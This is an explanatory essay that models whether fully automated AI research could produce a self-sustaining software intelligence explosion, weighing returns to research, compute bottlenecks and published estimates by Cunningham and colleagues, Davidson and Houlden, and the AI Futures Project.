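Suppose a company permanently raises its research effort, counting both labour and experiments, by 1%. The return to research, r, is the percentage by which its software efficiency ends up higher as a result. In the growth equation given with the square-root rule, r equals λ/β. It is high if extra effort speeds up progress a lot (a large λ) and low if improvements quickly get harder to find (a large β).

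With a return of 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. If a company's staff and chips stay the same and its next doubling takes 10 months, the two after that take 20 and 40 months. Under the square-root rule, a one-off fourfold speedup in labour doubles research effort, so the three doublings take 5, 10 and 20 months instead. Software progress still slows down, because each doubling still takes twice as long as the one before.

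Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the AI labour available. If compute did not hold research back, research effort would also double each time, and every doubling of efficiency would take 10 months. Under the square-root rule, twice the labour gives only 1.41 times the effort, so the second doubling takes 10 × 2 / 1.41, or 14 months, and the third takes 20. The table gives the same three doublings for other returns. It leaves out the loss from working in parallel, which would make all the changes more gradual.

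| Return to research (r) | Months per doubling, no compute bottleneck (a = 1) | Months per doubling, square-root rule (a = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 28, 80 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 14, 20 |
| 2 | 10, 7, 5 | 10, 10, 10 |
| 3 | 10, 6.3, 4.0 | 10, 8.9, 7.9 |

On these assumptions, software progress accelerates with fixed chips only if

r × a > 1

For an explosion, the return has to be above 2 under the square-root rule, or above 1.8 with the labour exponent of 0.55 that Redwood Research prefers. Full automation alone is therefore not enough. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an explosion would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or some other input runs short.

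### Speed ceilings that rise over time

A CES function also describes only one moment. If ρ is −1 and labour and compute have equal weights, unlimited labour can at most double the speed of software progress with today's chips and methods. This limit doesn't account for how next year's methods will change the usefulness of the same chips. Modelling that change requires a growth equation of the kind the economist Chad Jones introduced, in which past discoveries affect the rate of new ones. The CES function gives research effort at each moment, and the growth equation turns that effort into progress.

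Suppose a discovery doubles software efficiency, and researchers use it to run twice as many equally informative experiments on the same chips. The speed ceiling rises from 2 to 4 times the original research effort, and a second such discovery raises it to 8. If AI labour also doubles each time, research effort doubles because both inputs have doubled, even though labour and experiments are poor substitutes for each other. A return to research above 1 is then enough for progress to keep accelerating.

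However, if useful experiments have to grow along with the best models, the number of them does not increase. The ceiling on research effort then stays at 2, and the acceleration must end. How large experiments need to be therefore matters even more here than for the first speedup.

Modellers risk counting the benefit of cheaper experiments twice. Past researchers also gained from cheaper experiments, so a return to research estimated from their record already includes some of that benefit.

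### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of how strong the feedback is now. They multiply three terms, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software efficiency > 1

One calculation puts the return to research, r, at 1. If growth has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The calculation uses a 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples every year, and assumes that research effort does too, because staff and chips have both grown about that fast.

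The last term, 6.5, comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with their training compute. A "unit" is one step on the natural logarithmic scale, a 2.7-fold increase, so a doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency adds as much as doubling training compute. This assumption would be wrong if better algorithms help mainly in larger runs.

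The middle term, the gain in research productivity per ECI point, is the only one nobody has measured. It must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

To see whether this is likely, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is

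ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point

This is below 15%, so they conclude that AI progress was probably not sustaining its own acceleration over this period. The fourfold figure comes from the poll about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, so the true span is probably more than 16 points and the gain per point is probably lower.

The 9% figure also treats a gain in labour as a gain in total research effort. Research effort also includes experiments, which the poll did not ask about. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research output rises by less than the speed of human tasks, but they do not adjust the figure. With a labour exponent of 0.55, a fourfold labour speedup raises research effort 2.14-fold, and the gain per point falls to ln 2.14 / 16, or about 5%. The next table makes the same adjustment for lower estimates of the labour speedup.

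| Estimate of the labour speedup | Labour gain per ECI point | Research effort gain per ECI point (a = 0.55) | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's poll, 4 | 8.7% | 4.8% | 0.31 |
| Kwa's central estimate, 2.5 | 5.7% | 3.1% | 0.20 |
| Greenblatt's August 2026 estimate, 1.7 | 3.3% | 1.8% | 0.12 |

Research effort would have had to grow about 12-fold to reach the threshold on average over those 16 points. With an exponent of 0.55, this would have required a nearly 90-fold labour speedup.

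AI still amplifies progress when the product is below 1. If a company permanently adds 10% to its research effort and the product is 0.31, the better models that follow add another 3.1%, the models after those add about 1%, and so on, until software efficiency is about 14.5% higher than it would have been. With the unadjusted product of 0.56, it would be about 23% higher. With a product of 1 or above, the additions would never shrink.

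#### How firm the threshold is

The 15% threshold depends on the return to research. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in 2026, while research effort triples, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold and the adjusted 5% below it, so whether the threshold is met would depend on the compute bottleneck. If software efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found in small training runs, the threshold is about 42%.

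Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Most of the calibration's inputs come from before coding agents were useful.

An average over 16 points also does not show any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of how well people and models make research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the human researchers 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

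Anthropic's counts of merged code allow a rough check. They rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If coding was half of the work, the labour speedup rose from about 1.6 to 2.8. The ECI would rise about 7.5 points on trend over that half year, which implies that research effort grew by roughly 4% per point after the adjustment for compute. The average since February 2025, calculated the same way, is about 3.6%. The gain per point seems to be rising, but slowly and from far below the threshold, and wordier code could account for part of the rise.

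Under full automation, better models would improve all research labour, not just part of it. One more ECI point is worth about 16% to 35% more AI researchers, according to the older study that Cunningham and colleagues use. If AI did all the labour and the exponent stayed at 0.55, each point would add between 8% and 17% to research effort. The product of the three terms would then be between 0.54 and 1.07, so even a company with no human researchers might fall short of a self-sustaining acceleration.

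### After full automation

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts where that calculation ends, on the day an AI company fully automates its research. In its model, the company's stock of chips then stays the same, and people never pause the work to check it. Software progress speeds up on that day by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Better software then supplies more AI labour, which improves the software again.

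They measure software by its usefulness for research, so software doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Their return to research also counts only labour, so it already includes the labour exponent. Progress accelerates whenever this return is above 1.

Their estimate of this return begins with Epoch AI's data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then adjust it in five steps:

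| Reason for the adjustment | Return after it |
|---|---|
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after initial training also count | 4 |
| The compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for methods that suit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

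The two steps about fixed compute together reduce the return from 4 to 1.7. Davidson and Houlden estimate the larger reduction by comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in data that include gains from growing hardware, and every 16 months when OpenAI measured it at a fixed level of capability. Most of the other steps are guesses. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the return, which gives about a 40% chance that progress slows from the first day.

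The time each doubling takes follows from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is their labour-only return, and p is how strongly the pace responds to more AI researchers working in parallel. They set p at 0.3, the labour exponent of 0.5 multiplied by 0.6 for the loss from working in parallel. Software had been doubling every 3 months by their measure, so a speedup of 8 shortens this to about 11 days. With a return of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. But the return falls as software approaches its limits, dropping below 1 a sixth of the way there. Progress then begins to slow but remains much faster than before automation.

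The next table applies this formula to the first year, using the median estimate of how far software is from its limits. The figures are approximate and cover overall progress, half of which had come from software.

| Software speedup on the first day | Return to research | Years of overall progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 10 |
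| 32 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

If compute limited the first speedup to a factor of 2, a year of fully automated research would bring little more progress than an ordinary year. Software would improve twice as fast, but the company would lose the half of its progress that had come from new chips.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, varying each uncertain input. In about 60% of them, more than three years of overall progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. Three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress, so software in the first group advanced at least six times as fast as usual, on average, over that year. The probabilities hardly change if each new model takes time to train. If AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation, the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rises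 to about 32%, although they also chose more optimistic inputs for that version.

They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They assume a Cobb-Douglas function, so the labour exponent stays at one half however abundant AI labour becomes, which favours a long acceleration. They also assume that the company never adds chips, which favours a shorter one.

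### Research taste in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates two kinds of research labour that Davidson and Houlden combine. Coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, and research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

In this model, compute limits the gains from more coding labour but not the gains from better research taste. Coding labour and experiment compute are combined in a CES function with a median ρ of about −0.16, which makes the two inputs mild complements. With unlimited coding labour, research would go between 2 and about 200 times as fast, and this 90% range includes nearly every view of the speed ceiling. The model then multiplies the resulting number of experiments by research taste, or how well the experiments are chosen. An AI that chooses experiments twice as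 well therefore doubles research effort on the same chips, as if the labour exponent for taste were 1.

As AI takes over the coding, further gains in coding matter less and less because experiment compute runs short. The feedback then depends more on research taste, and progress can still accelerate if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With the inputs that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers, there is a 38% chance that better taste alone would be enough for this acceleration. In other simulations, the acceleration fades and the company needs more compute to reach superintelligence, which here means AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work.

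The evidence about taste is thin. The model assumes that a researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues at an AI company gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and that AI will continue along the same scale. An AI three times as far above the median as that researcher would get about 50 times as much. No human has ever been that good, so nobody knows whether that much more can be learned from an experiment. If taste comes mainly from seeing experimental results, as some researchers argue, a shortage of compute would limit it too.

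These assumptions about superhuman taste matter little for the present, because most research labour is still human. Redwood Research reads the model as implying that labour must speed up by a factor of about 8 to double the overall pace of progress. The assumptions hardly change that figure.

In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI fully automating coding, and a 60% chance within three years. The model's results were lower, at 26% and 43%. Lifland's estimates were higher partly because he thought a company with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs less compute.

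The AI Futures Project has since changed how it predicts the date of full coding automation. Its first version extrapolated METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it prefers to extrapolate the speedup that software engineers at AI companies get from AI. It tracks the speedup minus one, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling, and the next two doublings would bring speedups of 3 and 5. The forecast therefore depends directly on the disputed estimates of how much AI helps staff today. The project titled a further update, dated 10 November 2026, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", so the forecasts from December 2025 no longer represent its view.

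### A large speedup and a lasting acceleration

Full automation could make software progress many times faster without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. A compute bottleneck affects both the speedup and the acceleration, but it affects the acceleration much more.

The next table uses the labour speedup of about 231 implied by the scenario in the interviews with AI researchers. The third column gives the labour exponent for further increases in labour from that point, and the last gives the return to research needed to keep software progress accelerating. The CES rows assume equal weights. All the figures assume that each doubling of software efficiency doubles AI labour but does not reduce the compute each experiment needs.

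| Strength of the bottleneck | Software speedup at L = 231 | Labour exponent from there on | Return to research needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.7 | 45 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.55 | 20 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 4.3 | 0.10 | 9.8 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 2.0 | 0.004 | Over 200 |

With a ρ of −0.4, software progress would still become more than four times as fast. But the labour exponent would have dropped to 0.10, so sustaining the acceleration would require a return to research of almost 10, far above any of the estimates. Someone who believes in a speed ceiling of about 6 can therefore expect a large speed-up in software progress that later fades. If each doubling of software efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labour, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the required returns are half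 as high, which makes little difference in the bottom rows.

Sceptics expect such obstacles to increase as progress speeds up, because they think AI will first improve the parts of model training that are easiest to test, and the remaining parts will then limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, periods of acceleration that end by themselves. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process comes to need a tenth of the compute, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If it needs only a hundredth, the total falls to 50.5, and no further improvement can bring it below 50. Some methods also have a natural limit. For example, if a program runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, perfect code could only double the program's speed.

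Human researchers can also become the bottleneck. If an AI can write and run experiments but lacks judgement about which ones matter, the same few researchers still have to choose, and each extra copy of the AI adds less. The acceleration may also stay narrow, with AI becoming very good at optimising code and benchmark scores while its usefulness in messier work improves slowly.

The argument from growing obstacles explains well why an acceleration would end, but it does not show when. The obstacle might appear after software has become twice as efficient or a million times as efficient. AI could also ease the bottleneck itself, for example by developing good research taste. The METR article considers data, compute and the other possible bottlenecks in turn, and does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

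More chips would relieve some of these limits, but growth in chips at a constant rate does not make progress accelerate. If a company's compute triples every year, the extra compute contributes the same proportional gain each year. For compute to help sustain an acceleration, its growth has to speed up too. This could happen if better AI brought in more revenue and the company spent it on chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund much of their spending, so how much they can buy depends partly on what investors expect. The loop through revenue and chips is also slower than one that runs through software alone, because making chips and building data centres takes time.
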